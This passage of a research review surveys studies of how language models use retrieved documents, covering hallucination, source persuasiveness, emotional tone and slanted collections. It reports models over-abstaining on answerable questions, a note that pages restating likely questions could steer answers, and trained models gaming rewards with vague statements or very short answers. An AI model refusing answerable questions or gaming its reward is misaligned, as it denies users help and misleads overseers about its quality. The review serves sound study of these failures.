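A newer experiment suggests that some models have become more cautious. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used a program to write an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read extracts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and answered questions about them. Some questions asked for facts that the extract did not contain, and in 5,760 attempts no model invented an answer.

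The models found almost all the facts present in extracts of up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, layout affected the results, but not consistently. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku found 38% of the facts in plain text and 82% to 87% of the same facts in prose, a table, or text with headings and bullets. Claude Sonnet 5, at the greatest length, did best with plain text of the four layouts.

The caution also led to over-abstention, in which the models refused questions that the text could answer. Some questions contained a false figure, such as a star's width of 500 thousand kilometres where the text gave 412 thousand, and the right response was to correct it. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions with the shortest extract and 90% of them with 128,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5's refusals rose from 15% with the shortest extract to 79% with the longest. Eliav acknowledges that these refusals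 weaken the perfect record on missing facts, since a model that refuses nearly everything will never invent an answer.

This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed. It tested each combination of model, length and layout on 20 questions, each asked three times, and its discussion of which layout is worst contradicts its own figures in places. The finding that none of the five models invented facts is better supported, but missing facts are easy to notice in an invented universe because the models have no prior knowledge of it to fill the gaps. Gemma's errors in the Google study occurred on questions about the real world, where a model can draw a plausible answer from memory.

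### What makes a document persuasive

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed questions and real web pages that argued for opposite answers, then recorded which page's answer a model adopted. The model's choice depended heavily on how closely a page matched the question, and little on scientific references or a neutral tone, which people consider important.

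A retriever selects pages for their relevance to the question. If the model then weighs them by relevance too, repeating the user's words helps a page at both stages, while citing evidence hardly helps it at all. Someone who wants to influence answers could exploit this by writing a page that restates a likely question and answers it directly.

Labels on a document can also change how a model treats it. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, Abolghasemi (2026) gave models a question and retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. Abolghasemi labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, giving the useful document one label and all the others the opposite one. The models answered the question and cited their sources, and Abolghasemi repeated the test with the labels swapped and the text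 unchanged.

Llama 3, for example, cited the useful document in 77.8% of its answers when that document was tagged as human-written and the others as machine-written, but in 69.2% when the tags were swapped. The swap also reduced the share of its citations that pointed to the useful document from 59.9% to 44.8%. Across three models and two question sets, the human tag raised one or the other of these measures by 5 to 18 percentage points. The tags had this effect even when they were false, so the models were responding to the tags rather than to some quality of human writing.

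In the main results, altering the documents' tags changed the share of correct answers by less than three percentage points. The model wrote much the same answer but cited a different document, which fits the earlier finding that a citation need not show where an answer came from. Abolghasemi tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and two small open models, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown. Experiments on sycophancy to context examine labels that indicate how trustworthy a source is.

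### Copying and recall inside the network

In all these experiments, the conflict between document and memory is observed from outside the model, but part of it is also visible inside. A language model is a stack of layers that contain attention heads and feed-forward networks. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, which is how a number from a source passage can reach the answer. Feed-forward networks transform the information at each position and store much of what the model learned in training. Both add their results to a shared vector, the residual stream, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from its final state.

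For a simplified example, take the pool again, with £900,000 in the post and £400,000 in the model's memory. Suppose that copying adds 3 points to the score of the first figure and recall adds 2 to the score of the second. If these were the only candidates, the model would write £900,000 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(3 − 2)) ≈ 0.73

If recall added 4 points instead, the probability of copying would fall to 0.27. Stronger recall therefore makes copying less likely but does not rule it out, which matches the gradual effect of confidence in ClashEval.

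Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) developed *ReDeEP*, a method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved passages. They measured how much the attention heads that copy from the passages contributed to each part of an answer, and how much the feed-forward networks added from the model's memory. Hallucinations tended to occur where the feed-forward networks contributed too much and the copying heads failed to pass on the retrieved information. They used both measurements to flag likely hallucinations, and reduced hallucinations by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward contribution while the model wrote.

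If the document is false, that adjustment would push the model further towards the false value. An internal measure of this kind can indicate that an answer depends more on the model's memory than on the text, but not which of the two is correct.

Some feed-forward components also push the model towards the answer in its context, although *ReDeEP* associates these networks with memory. The division of labour is therefore less clear than the simplified example suggests. Li and colleagues searched one of the Qwen3 models for feed-forward neurons that became more active when false worked examples were present and that favoured the false answer. The leading candidates were in the last few layers. When the researchers reset 50 of these neurons to the values they had without the examples, the scores shifted slightly towards the true answer, while resetting comparable neurons chosen at random had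 almost no effect. They don't claim that these neurons alone decide the outcome.

### Training models when to trust, answer or abstain

Prompts and filters leave the model itself as it was. Three recent methods train it to handle bad information better.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train a model to respond differently in four situations:

| | The passages contain the answer | The passages do not contain the answer |
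|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | give the answer | give the answer from memory |
| **The model does not know it** | take the answer from the passages | "I don't know" |

In the bottom-right case, training penalizes even a correct answer, because it could only be a lucky guess. The top-right case departs from the strict definition of faithfulness, because Shin and colleagues want the model to ignore the useless passages and answer from its internal knowledge.

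ERA estimates the model's evidence from memory and from the passages separately to tell the cases apart. A single probability would not be enough, since 50% can mean either that there is no evidence or that strong evidence points both ways. ERA draws on a theory that leaves part of the belief unassigned when evidence is scarce. In a simplified version with two possible answers, e units of evidence for one answer give it a belief of e / (e + 2) and leave 2 / (e + 2) as uncertainty. If the passages provide 8 units for one answer and memory provides 6 for the other, the beliefs are 0.8 and 0.75, and the conflict is their product, 0.6. If memory provided only 1 unit, its belief would be 0.33 and the conflict 0.27, so there would be less reason for caution in using the passages.

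Shin and colleagues report that their method balances answering and abstaining better than competing methods, including on a new set of questions about events from Wikipedia. The method requires a good deal of preparation, since sorting the training questions takes the correct answers, repeated samples of the model's answers without passages, and another model's judgment of whether the passages contain the answer. The sorting is also coarse, because a set of passages counts as good if any one of them contains the right answer, even if another contains a convincing wrong one.

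*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieval during training instead of when a user asks a question. The model writes an answer from memory, a program retrieves web pages on the subject, and a second model checks whether the answer contradicts the pages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also gets a 1. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages the trained model from giving that reply to everything.

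On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the training changed Qwen3-8B's answers as follows. The figures for correct answers and for abstentions before training come from combining the paper's percentages:

| Per 1,000 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 204 | about 180 |
| Incorrect | 712 | 268 |
| "I don't know" | about 84 | 552 |

The model made 444 fewer errors and gave about 24 fewer correct answers. That trade would probably suit someone checking a drug dose but not someone playing a quiz. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was the same as before, so the model had not lost knowledge. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

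With the all-or-nothing reward, scores on instruction following, mathematics and programming stayed about the same on average. Rewarding the share of supported claims instead did more damage, lowering the score on one test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2. Models trained that way learned to raise their reward with vague or irrelevant true statements. The all-or-nothing reward could also be exploited. When the penalty for drift was too weak, the model wrote very short answers, which contained few errors because they made few claims.

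Chen and colleagues tested the trained model without documents, so their results don't show whether it would repeat a false claim from a passage it was given. Errors in the sources also affect the training, because the model loses its reward if it contradicts a falsehood that the retrieved pages repeat.

The method that deals most directly with false context comes from Li and colleagues, who train models on pairs of prompts. The worked examples in one prompt follow a rule that applies to the question, while those in the other follow a private or hypothetical rule that doesn't. The correct answer is the same in both, so the model has to learn to tell from the surrounding text whether its answer should follow the examples.

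Three of the four models became better at resisting false rules after training. Among answers that matched either the true or the false rule, the share matching the true one rose from 27.5% to 34.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.1% to 36.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 20.5% to 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B it stayed at about 27%. All four models also improved by 5 to 6 points on the ordinary test of learning from examples, so they had not only learned to ignore their input. Two existing training methods that only teach models to learn from examples mostly made them more likely to follow false rules. One of these methods cut Llama's share of true answers to 4.3%.

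A model could also pass this test by learning a crude shortcut, such as ignoring anything described as private. To check for this, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that called a rule private in one version and official in the other. Both versions said the rule applied to the question. The trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both in 97% of cases, which is evidence against its having learned that shortcut.

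Even after training, Qwen3-14B followed the false rule in 55% of all cases and gave the true answer in 32%. The training prompts also resemble the test prompts, with the same kind of worked examples and the same hints that a rule is someone's private theory. A web page that gives a wrong drug dose usually has no such hint.

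## Experiments on the emotional tone of sources

A factually correct passage can still have an angry or mocking tone. That tone could lead a model to misread the passage and get a fact wrong, or the model could read the facts correctly but adopt the same tone in its answer. Researchers can detect misreading by asking short factual questions and counting the right answers. This method can't detect whether the model adopts the tone, because an answer like "1962" doesn't convey any.

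### Sarcastic passages

In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman and colleagues retrieved passages for each question in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answerable from Wikipedia. Five language models then rewrote the passages in eleven tones: anger, condescension, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, humour, sadness, sarcasm and surprise. Crowdworkers gave the rewritten passages an average of 3.2 out of 5 for conveying the intended tone and 3.4 for realism, so the emotion was recognisable but not always convincing.

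Of the eleven tones, the researchers tested only sarcasm on question answering. Models answered from ten passages at a time, in four conditions:

- **Plain:** the original Wikipedia passages.
- **Accurate sarcasm:** sarcastic versions of all the passages, with the facts intact.
- **False sarcasm, placed:** mostly plain passages, but with a sarcastic passage containing altered facts directly before each of the first two correct ones. Accurate sarcastic versions also replaced some of the passages that lacked the answer.
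- **False sarcasm, retrieved:** the researchers added the sarcastic falsehoods to the searchable collection and let the retriever choose the ten passages.

If a passage contained the answer to the question, the false version gave a wrong answer instead. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered these shares of the questions correctly:

| Condition | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | Mistral-8B | Mistral-Large |
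|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.6% | 50.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Accurate sarcasm | 45.4% | 48.9% | 46.3% | 47.0% |
| False sarcasm, placed | 41.4% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| False sarcasm, retrieved | 41.6% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 44.4% |

Sarcastic but accurate sources made little difference. They lowered scores by at most 2 points, and Mistral-Large did slightly better with them. Sarcastic sources that were false lowered scores by 2 to 6 points.

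That larger loss could come entirely from the false facts, since no condition stated the same falsehoods in plain prose. A person who notices that a passage is sarcastic may stop trusting its literal claims, and a model that did the same would be misled less by a sarcastic falsehood than by a plainly stated one. Testing whether this happened would require the plain version.

### A warning in the prompt and a neutral rewrite

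The researchers tried two remedies. One was an "intent prompt", which told the model to consider the connotation of each passage and labelled the passages that a separate sarcasm detector had flagged. The other added a step before the model read anything: a rewriter turned every passage into neutral prose. They made this rewriter by training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 sentences, each in ten parallel versions, to convert text from one tone to another. The following figures are differences, in percentage points, from the results with the ordinary prompt:

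| Model and remedy | Plain | Accurate sarcasm | False sarcasm, placed | False sarcasm, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, intent prompt | +3.4 | +1.5 | +6.8 | +5.8 |
| Llama2-70B, intent prompt | −3.3 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-8B, intent prompt | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-Large, intent prompt | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Llama2-7B, prompt and rewriter | +2.5 | +5.3 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
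| Llama2-70B, prompt and rewriter | −0.2 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Mistral-8B, prompt and rewriter | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Large, prompt and rewriter | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The paper's text reports that the intent prompt improved Llama2-70B's performance by 3.9%, but its results show that the prompt lowered performance in all four conditions. The prompt helped the smaller Llama2 model considerably, even on plain passages, which had no sarcasm to interpret. It may therefore have helped partly by making the model read more carefully or answer in a more convenient form.

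The rewriter helped both Llama2 models and made almost no difference to the Mistral models. Llama2-70B scored 52.3% on neutral rewrites of the sarcastic passages, compared with 50.9% on the original, sarcasm-free Wikipedia text. Removing sarcasm can't explain a score higher than the one on the original text, so either the rewriting made the passages easier in some other way or the difference is noise.

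*Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), a companion paper, tested the same rewriter with two Qwen2 models in place of the Mistral ones. It reports an average gain of 2.8 points on sarcastic but accurate text and almost none when sarcastic falsehoods were present. The gains are measured against the intent prompt rather than the ordinary one. This overstates the rewriter's benefit for Llama2-70B, because some of that model's gain only undoes the harm the intent prompt had caused. The two Qwen2 models gained 1.2 and 0.2 points.

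Rewriting a false passage in a neutral tone doesn't correct it. If the passage is sarcastic, the rewrite repeats the falsehood calmly and removes the mocking tone that might have kept the model from taking it literally. An operator who rewrites every search result would lose that evidence along with the unwanted emotional language.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are history and don't show how well current models read sarcasm.

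### Emotional passages from old books

Passages that a language model has rewritten may not resemble what angry or frightened people write. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, therefore built AURA-QA, a set of 14,400 questions about human-written passages from Project Gutenberg's public-domain books. A classifier picked out passages with one dominant tone, and the researchers kept a passage only if three larger language models all confirmed the label. The labels are still rough, since the models' labels matched the majority of human annotators in 58% of cases, and the annotators matched one another in 63%.

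The questions are factual and have answers of one to three words. For example, one passage describes plains so stony that they would soon disable an unshod horse, and its question is why such horses can't chase guanacos there. Language models wrote the questions, and the researchers kept a question only if the model that wrote it could answer it from the passage but a smaller model from the same family could not.

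Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 48% of the questions on neutral passages, 36% on happy ones and 31% on angry ones. Fine-tuning the model on such questions raised all the scores but left a 16-point gap between neutral and angry passages. The table lists the scores before fine-tuning, along with two properties of the material. The last column shows the share of sampled questions for which most human annotators gave exactly the expected answer.

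| Tone of passage | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Average length in words | Human answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48% | 177 | 47% |
| Excitement | 39% | 59 | 47% |
| Sarcasm | 39% | 51 | 40% |
| Disgust | 38% | 44 | 41% |
| Happiness | 36% | 77 | 42% |
| Surprise | 36% | 48 | 39% |
| Fear | 34% | 57 | 49% |
| Sadness | 34% | 70 | 45% |
| Anger | 31% | 49 | 37% |

The passages differ in more than tone. Neutral passages are more than three times as long as angry ones, and a longer excerpt is more likely to explain who "he" is or where the scene takes place. Angry passages probably also describe different events and use different vocabulary. People, too, gave the expected answer least often on angry passages, so those questions may be harder or have answers that can be phrased in several ways.

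How hard the passages are for people doesn't fully explain the model's results. The model scored 14 points lower on fearful passages than on neutral ones, even though people did equally well on both.

The sarcasm results give another reason to doubt that tone explains most of the gap. When researchers rewrote Wikipedia passages sarcastically but kept the facts, the four models' scores fell by at most 2 points. In AURA-QA, where the sarcastic and neutral passages are different texts, the difference is 9 points. The two experiments also use different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. A better test would be to rewrite each emotional passage from AURA-QA in neutral prose and ask the same question about both versions.

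### Where the model directs its attention

Reichman and colleagues also looked inside the network for an explanation. An attention head assigns each token a set of weights over the tokens before it, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers calculated, among other things, how far these weights reached and how widely they spread. A common measure of spread is entropy,

−Σ a · ln(a)

where a is the weight on each token. Entropy is 0 if one token receives all the weight and rises as more tokens share it.

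A simple statistical model could predict from these measurements alone whether an answer was correct, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The best predictors were measurements of the answer's words where they appeared in the passage. The language model was more often right when these words attended to only a few other tokens. Another program could identify a passage's tone from the attention measurements in 86% of cases. Attention was spread widely in excited and angry passages and concentrated on nearby tokens in sad and disgusted ones. Sarcasm differed most from the other tones.

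The evidence that anger scatters the model's attention, and that scattered attention causes mistakes, is only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Length is a possible confounder, because equal weights over 60 tokens give an entropy of about 4.1 and equal weights over 200 tokens give 5.3, whatever the text's mood. The scores don't fit this explanation well either. The model did worse on sad passages than on excited ones, even though sad passages went with concentrated attention, which should help.

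The researchers also trained three models to be less affected by tone. They gave each model the same passage in two different tones and penalised differences between its internal representations of the two versions, except in the directions they had identified as carrying emotion. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this training raised the average score over four sets of questions by 0.2 to 6.8 points in all twelve combinations of model and training data.

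The exception is AURA-QA itself, on which models trained with the penalty on AURA-QA scored 5 to 8 points lower than models trained on it in the ordinary way. If tone caused most of the errors on emotional passages, this training should have helped most there. But training on the rewritten passages without the penalty also lowered the scores, so the artificial rewrites may have caused the drop.

### Whether the tone reaches the answer

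A direct test of tone transfer would give a model the same facts in calm and in angry wording and ask for answers of at least a paragraph. The Wikipedia passages in eleven tones would suit this test well, but Reichman and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct. AURA-QA allows three words per answer, too few for this test. Experiments with "spin" in medical abstracts (next section) come closer, but they vary how favourably a text presents its results, not how angry it is. The case of xAI's chatbot Grok (discussed in a later section) comes from a live product, with no calm version for comparison.

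Direct evidence on answers grounded in sources is thin. The closest published work is on summaries, which tend to have a weaker emotional tone than their sources. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) describes "sentiment drift", a systematic shift towards neutral wording in summaries that mostly keep the facts. The paper attributes much of this shift to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs people prefer. RLHF usually includes a penalty, called KL regularisation, for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. The paper identifies this penalty as a main cause of the lost sentiment and proposes a version that takes sentiment into account. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) works out how much each part of the training objective contributes to the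 drift.

Both works treat the loss of emotion as a fault, and for some purposes it is. A manager who reads a summary of customer complaints needs to know that the customers are furious. But the summary can report their anger in plain words, and a measure that only compares the sentiment of the two texts would count that as drift.

A summary can be more neutral than its source and still pick up some of the source's emotional tone. In the invented example from the section on measuring tone, 8% of a source's words are emotional, and an answer from a calm version of the source has 1.5%. If a summary of the angry version has 3%, it is far calmer than its source but twice as emotional as it would have been with a calm source, and it carries over (3 − 1.5) / (8 − 1.5) ≈ 0.23 of the excess. Studies of sentiment drift compare the summary only with its source, so they can show that some of the emotion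 disappears but not whether any carries over. Testing for that also requires a summary of the calm version.

### Words that become likelier once they are in the prompt

Contextual entrainment is one mechanism that could produce tone transfer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a language model raises the probability of any token that has already appeared in its input, whether or not the token is relevant. For instance, when they put "On the inside, bananas are white" before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside, the model gave "white" a higher probability as the answer. When they put only a random word such as "Promotion" before the question, the probability of "Promotion" rose instead.

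The measured words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and mentioning one in the input multiplied its probability by 10 to 100. False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. The effect appeared in all five models tested, the older GPT-2 XL and four Llama models.

The researchers also found attention heads responsible for the effect, between 3% and 10% of the total. When they set the output of these heads to zero, most of the effect vanished and the models answered much as they did with no added text. This is stronger evidence than the attention measurements for emotional passages, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result.

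If the same thing happens with emotional words, the post about Millbrook Pool would make "spineless" likelier in an answer about the council. Suppose that an answer has 20 places where the word could fit, and that its probability at each is 0.0001 when it is absent from the input. The chance that it appears at least once is then about 0.2%. If its presence in the post raises the probability a hundredfold, to 0.01, the chance becomes

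1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

if each place is independent. A small change per word can therefore matter over a whole paragraph.

Niu and colleagues did not test whether entrainment transfers tone. They measured only the next word after a short factual prompt, and none of their experiments was about emotion. Entrainment also raises the probability of the post's plain words, such as "council" and "library", so it doesn't specifically favour the insult "spineless". It makes that word more likely both in the model's own voice and inside quotation marks, but only its use in the model's own voice is tone transfer.

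Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, come somewhat closer to the question. They tested whole sentences in 26 models and included opinions, which they based on items from the World Values Survey. In one example, the input contains a statement that the speaker prefers neighbours who share their language and customs, followed by an unrelated question about how important family is. For each sentence s of n tokens, they calculated

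(1/n) · Σ [ln p(token | context and question) − ln p(token | question alone)]

where each probability also takes into account the earlier tokens of s. A value of 2 would mean that the context made each token about seven times as likely on average. Sentences from the input became likelier on both the factual and the opinion questions, even when they were false.

This measure feeds the sentence to the model word by word and records the probability the model assigns to each next word. If the sentence is already in the prompt, the model can easily predict everything after the first few words by copying. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the model would have started the sentence by itself, let alone adopted the opinion.

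The copying effect weakened as models grew, in families that ranged up to 72 billion parameters. This suggests that large commercial models copy less than the small models researchers often study. But the context had a stronger influence on sentences that did not appear in it as model size increased, so a larger model may react to its input in ways that can't be detected from copied words.

### Emotional wording that models add themselves

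Some of the emotion in an answer may come from the model rather than the source. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

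The models' revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the drafts and 24% to 38% more negative ones, as counted with the NRC lexicon. These increases are relative, so if 4% of a draft's words were positive, about 5.5% to 6% of a revision's words would be. The students' revisions typically changed each kind of emotional word by less than 5%. Without the expert's comments, the models added even more emotional wording. The paper's introduction says that the models roughly doubled positive and negative language, which is more than these figures show.

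The drafts were argumentative essays, so the experiment does not show that models add emotion to neutral text. Word counts are also a poor measure of how the revisions sound. The revisions used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, and their language was more formal and analytical, so a reader might well find them colder than the drafts.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to "truly reap their advantages".

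In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some of them with a chatbot. Essays that took neither side were 69% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text than among those who had it write none. Models can thus make a text's position more neutral in one setting and its vocabulary more emotional in another.

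### Emotion in the user's message

More researchers have studied emotional users than emotional sources, and their results don't carry over directly to sources. When a user is distressed, a gentler reply may be appropriate because the model is answering that person. Anger in a retrieved document comes from its author, who isn't part of the conversation.

In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, and reports an "emotional rebound", in which negative questions seldom received negative answers. In the paper's detailed results, 11.5% of the answers to negative questions were negative, 53.8% neutral and 34.6% positive. The abstract instead gives about 14%, 58% and 28%, which match the paper's distribution for all 156 answers, so it probably reports the overall figures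 by mistake.

A more basic problem is that the questions differ in what they assume but hardly in emotion. The neutral version of one question is whether coffee improves concentration. The positive version calls this obvious, and the negative version calls it dubious and adds "Don't you think so?" GPT-4 also rated its own answers, and it rated their stance (affirmative or negative) rather than their mood. An answer agreeing that the claim was dubious might have counted as affirmative. The study's figures for sensitive topics such as justice and drugs also vary greatly with the tone of the question, contrary to its conclusion that tone had no effect there. These problems make the study weak evidence for a rebound.

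Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) report in *Prompt Sentiment* that five models had an average factual score of 92.3% with neutral prompts, 89.7% with positive ones and 84.5% with negative ones. Here too, the wording sometimes changed the question, as with "Discuss economic policies in 2024" and "Why are 2024 policies failing?" The figures deserve little weight because the authors work for an AI company, describe their methods only briefly and tested models as old as Claude 1.3.

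Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that training models to sound warmer and more empathetic made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this claim in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. As a control, they trained models on the same 15,870 chatbot conversations twice, once with the replies rewritten to sound warm and once with the original replies.

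Training on the original replies hurt performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. On mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model's score fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from training on casual conversations unlike the test questions.

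Warmth itself may still lower scores. On general knowledge questions, two of the three models scored 4 points lower with warm replies than with the original ones, while the third scored 9 points higher. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, which had 1,617. That could have increased the harm from the conversations themselves, so their control doesn't establish how much of the earlier study's loss came from the conversations rather than from warmth.

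Shi and colleagues built a test called EMOFACT to measure how the user's own emotion affects a model's answers. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each one, for a total of 13,312 variants. The question itself stayed the same, unlike in the two studies from 2025. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, each in its original form and in two versions with further training on tone.

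Emotion made the models better on some measures and worse on others. Accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six cases, with the largest drop, from 43% to 29%, in the original Llama model. That model sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering the medical question, but it improved by 11 points on mathematics. Honesty scores, which measure whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states, rose by 5 to 24 points in all six cases. Among the emotional remarks, desperate ones raised honesty scores most in all three Llama versions and lowered medical accuracy most in two of them.

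The position of the emotional remark also mattered. In one of the Llama versions with further training, honesty rose by 37 points and medical accuracy fell by 5 when the remark followed the question. When the remark came first, honesty rose by 12 points and accuracy fell by 2. EMOFACT contains no retrieved passages, but a researcher could adapt it by moving the same desperate sentence from the user's message into a document and checking whether the model still reacts to it.

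## Experiments with one-sided and slanted sources

Sources can slant an answer without emotional wording. A set of documents can be true and calmly worded but come mostly from one side, as with the ten arguments about a road toll. A single document can also mislead by describing a weak result as promising.

### True documents from one side

Yang and colleagues tested one-sided selection on 210 controversial questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as selling birth control without a prescription. Their original collection had 738 documents arguing for a position and 740 arguing against. They made two more versions, one with extra documents only on the "for" side and the other with extra documents only on the "against" side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after settling their disagreements, found that the sources supported every verifiable claim in them.

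For each question, the system gave Claude Opus 4.8 the five top-ranked documents, and GPT-5 mini judged the answer's stance. The figures are mean stance scores, from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports). The share is the average proportion of added documents among those for or against a topic.

| Share of added documents | Added documents support | Added documents oppose | Difference |
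|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.244 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.427 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |

With the original collection, supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by nine. At the highest share, supporting answers led by about 78 when the added documents were supportive and trailed by about 68 when they were opposed. A slight, consistent bias in GPT-5 mini's judgments would cancel out in the last column.

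The search increased the imbalance. At the highest share, the added documents made up 18.9% of the documents for and against, but 35% of what the model read when they were supportive and 28% when opposed. Someone who inspected the whole collection would therefore underestimate how slanted the evidence behind an answer was.

The instructions may have strengthened the effect, because they required the model to answer in three to five sentences from the documents alone and not to call the documents insufficient. A system allowed to warn readers about its sources might do better.

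### A fixed mix of documents

Yang and colleagues' remedy comes after the search and before the answer. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. A program then picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group is short, the program looks as far down as rank 50. Yang and colleagues also tell the model that the documents may be unbalanced and instruct it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

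In the eight conditions in the table, the remedy brought the stance score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350, and every remaining score was within 0.04 of zero. The two reductions at the lowest share could be due to chance. The researchers also tried four other models at the highest share:

| Model | Supporting documents added: before → after | Opposing documents added: before → after |
|---|---|---|
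| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 → +0.063 | −0.424 → −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 → +0.045 | −0.095 → +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 → +0.053 | −0.353 → −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 → +0.058 | −0.314 → +0.043 |

All four models shifted towards the added documents, though Gemma shifted little towards the opposing ones.

Most of the correction came from choosing different documents. At the two highest shares, the instruction alone moved Claude's score 0.019 to 0.130 closer to zero, while the fixed mix alone moved it 0.186 to 0.287 closer.

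Choosing documents that differ from one another was also less reliable. When the added documents were opposed, this method included slightly fewer of them than the fixed mix did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99). However, its stance score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the fixed mix without the instruction. When the added documents were supportive, the two methods did not clearly differ.

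The remedy depends on the classifier, which sometimes mistakes criticism of one thing for opposition to another. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposing. The five selected documents were balanced according to their labels, but four were actually supportive, one was neutral and none were opposed. At least one of the five selected documents was mislabelled for 30% of questions when the added documents were supportive and 23% when they were opposed. The complete remedy still left little overall slant among those questions.

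The researchers found no clear loss of answer quality. GPT-5.4 rated answers on five-point scales, without knowing which ones came from the system with the remedy:

| Quality | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Support from sources | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Verifiable accuracy | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Coverage of arguments | 4.00 | 4.51 |

Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also gave the remedy's answers slightly higher scores on average, although they agreed on which answer was better overall in only 60% of pairs. All these ratings come from the original collection, with nothing added, so they don't show how good the answers are when the remedy has to correct a slanted collection. The extra computation was small. Classifying 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer on a graphics processor, or 16% on an ordinary processor.

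### Finding a discourse in COVID-19 research

Stance scores need a question with two sides. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, looked for a looser kind of slant, which they call a discourse: a characteristic way of writing about a subject. They collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted scientific standards. (The follow-up paper counts 116 and 991 articles in the two groups, which adds up to 1,107.)

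Lexical multidimensional analysis finds discourses from words that occur together. The researchers first listed the words that were unusually common in one group of articles compared with the other. They then looked for words that often appeared within four words of these keywords. For example, the articles on disputed treatments tended to use "hospitalized", "early" and "mortality" near "patients", while the others used "asymptomatic", "efficacy" and "safety". The researchers kept the 500 strongest word pairs from each group and recorded which articles contained each pair.

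A statistical method called factor analysis then grouped the word pairs that tended to appear in the same articles. Each group forms a dimension with two ends, and articles at one end mostly lack the pairs typical of the other. An expert read the articles nearest the ends and named the discourses. The two ends need not be opposites. In one dimension, articles that endorse disputed drugs are at one end, and articles about the pandemic's effects on mental health are at the other.

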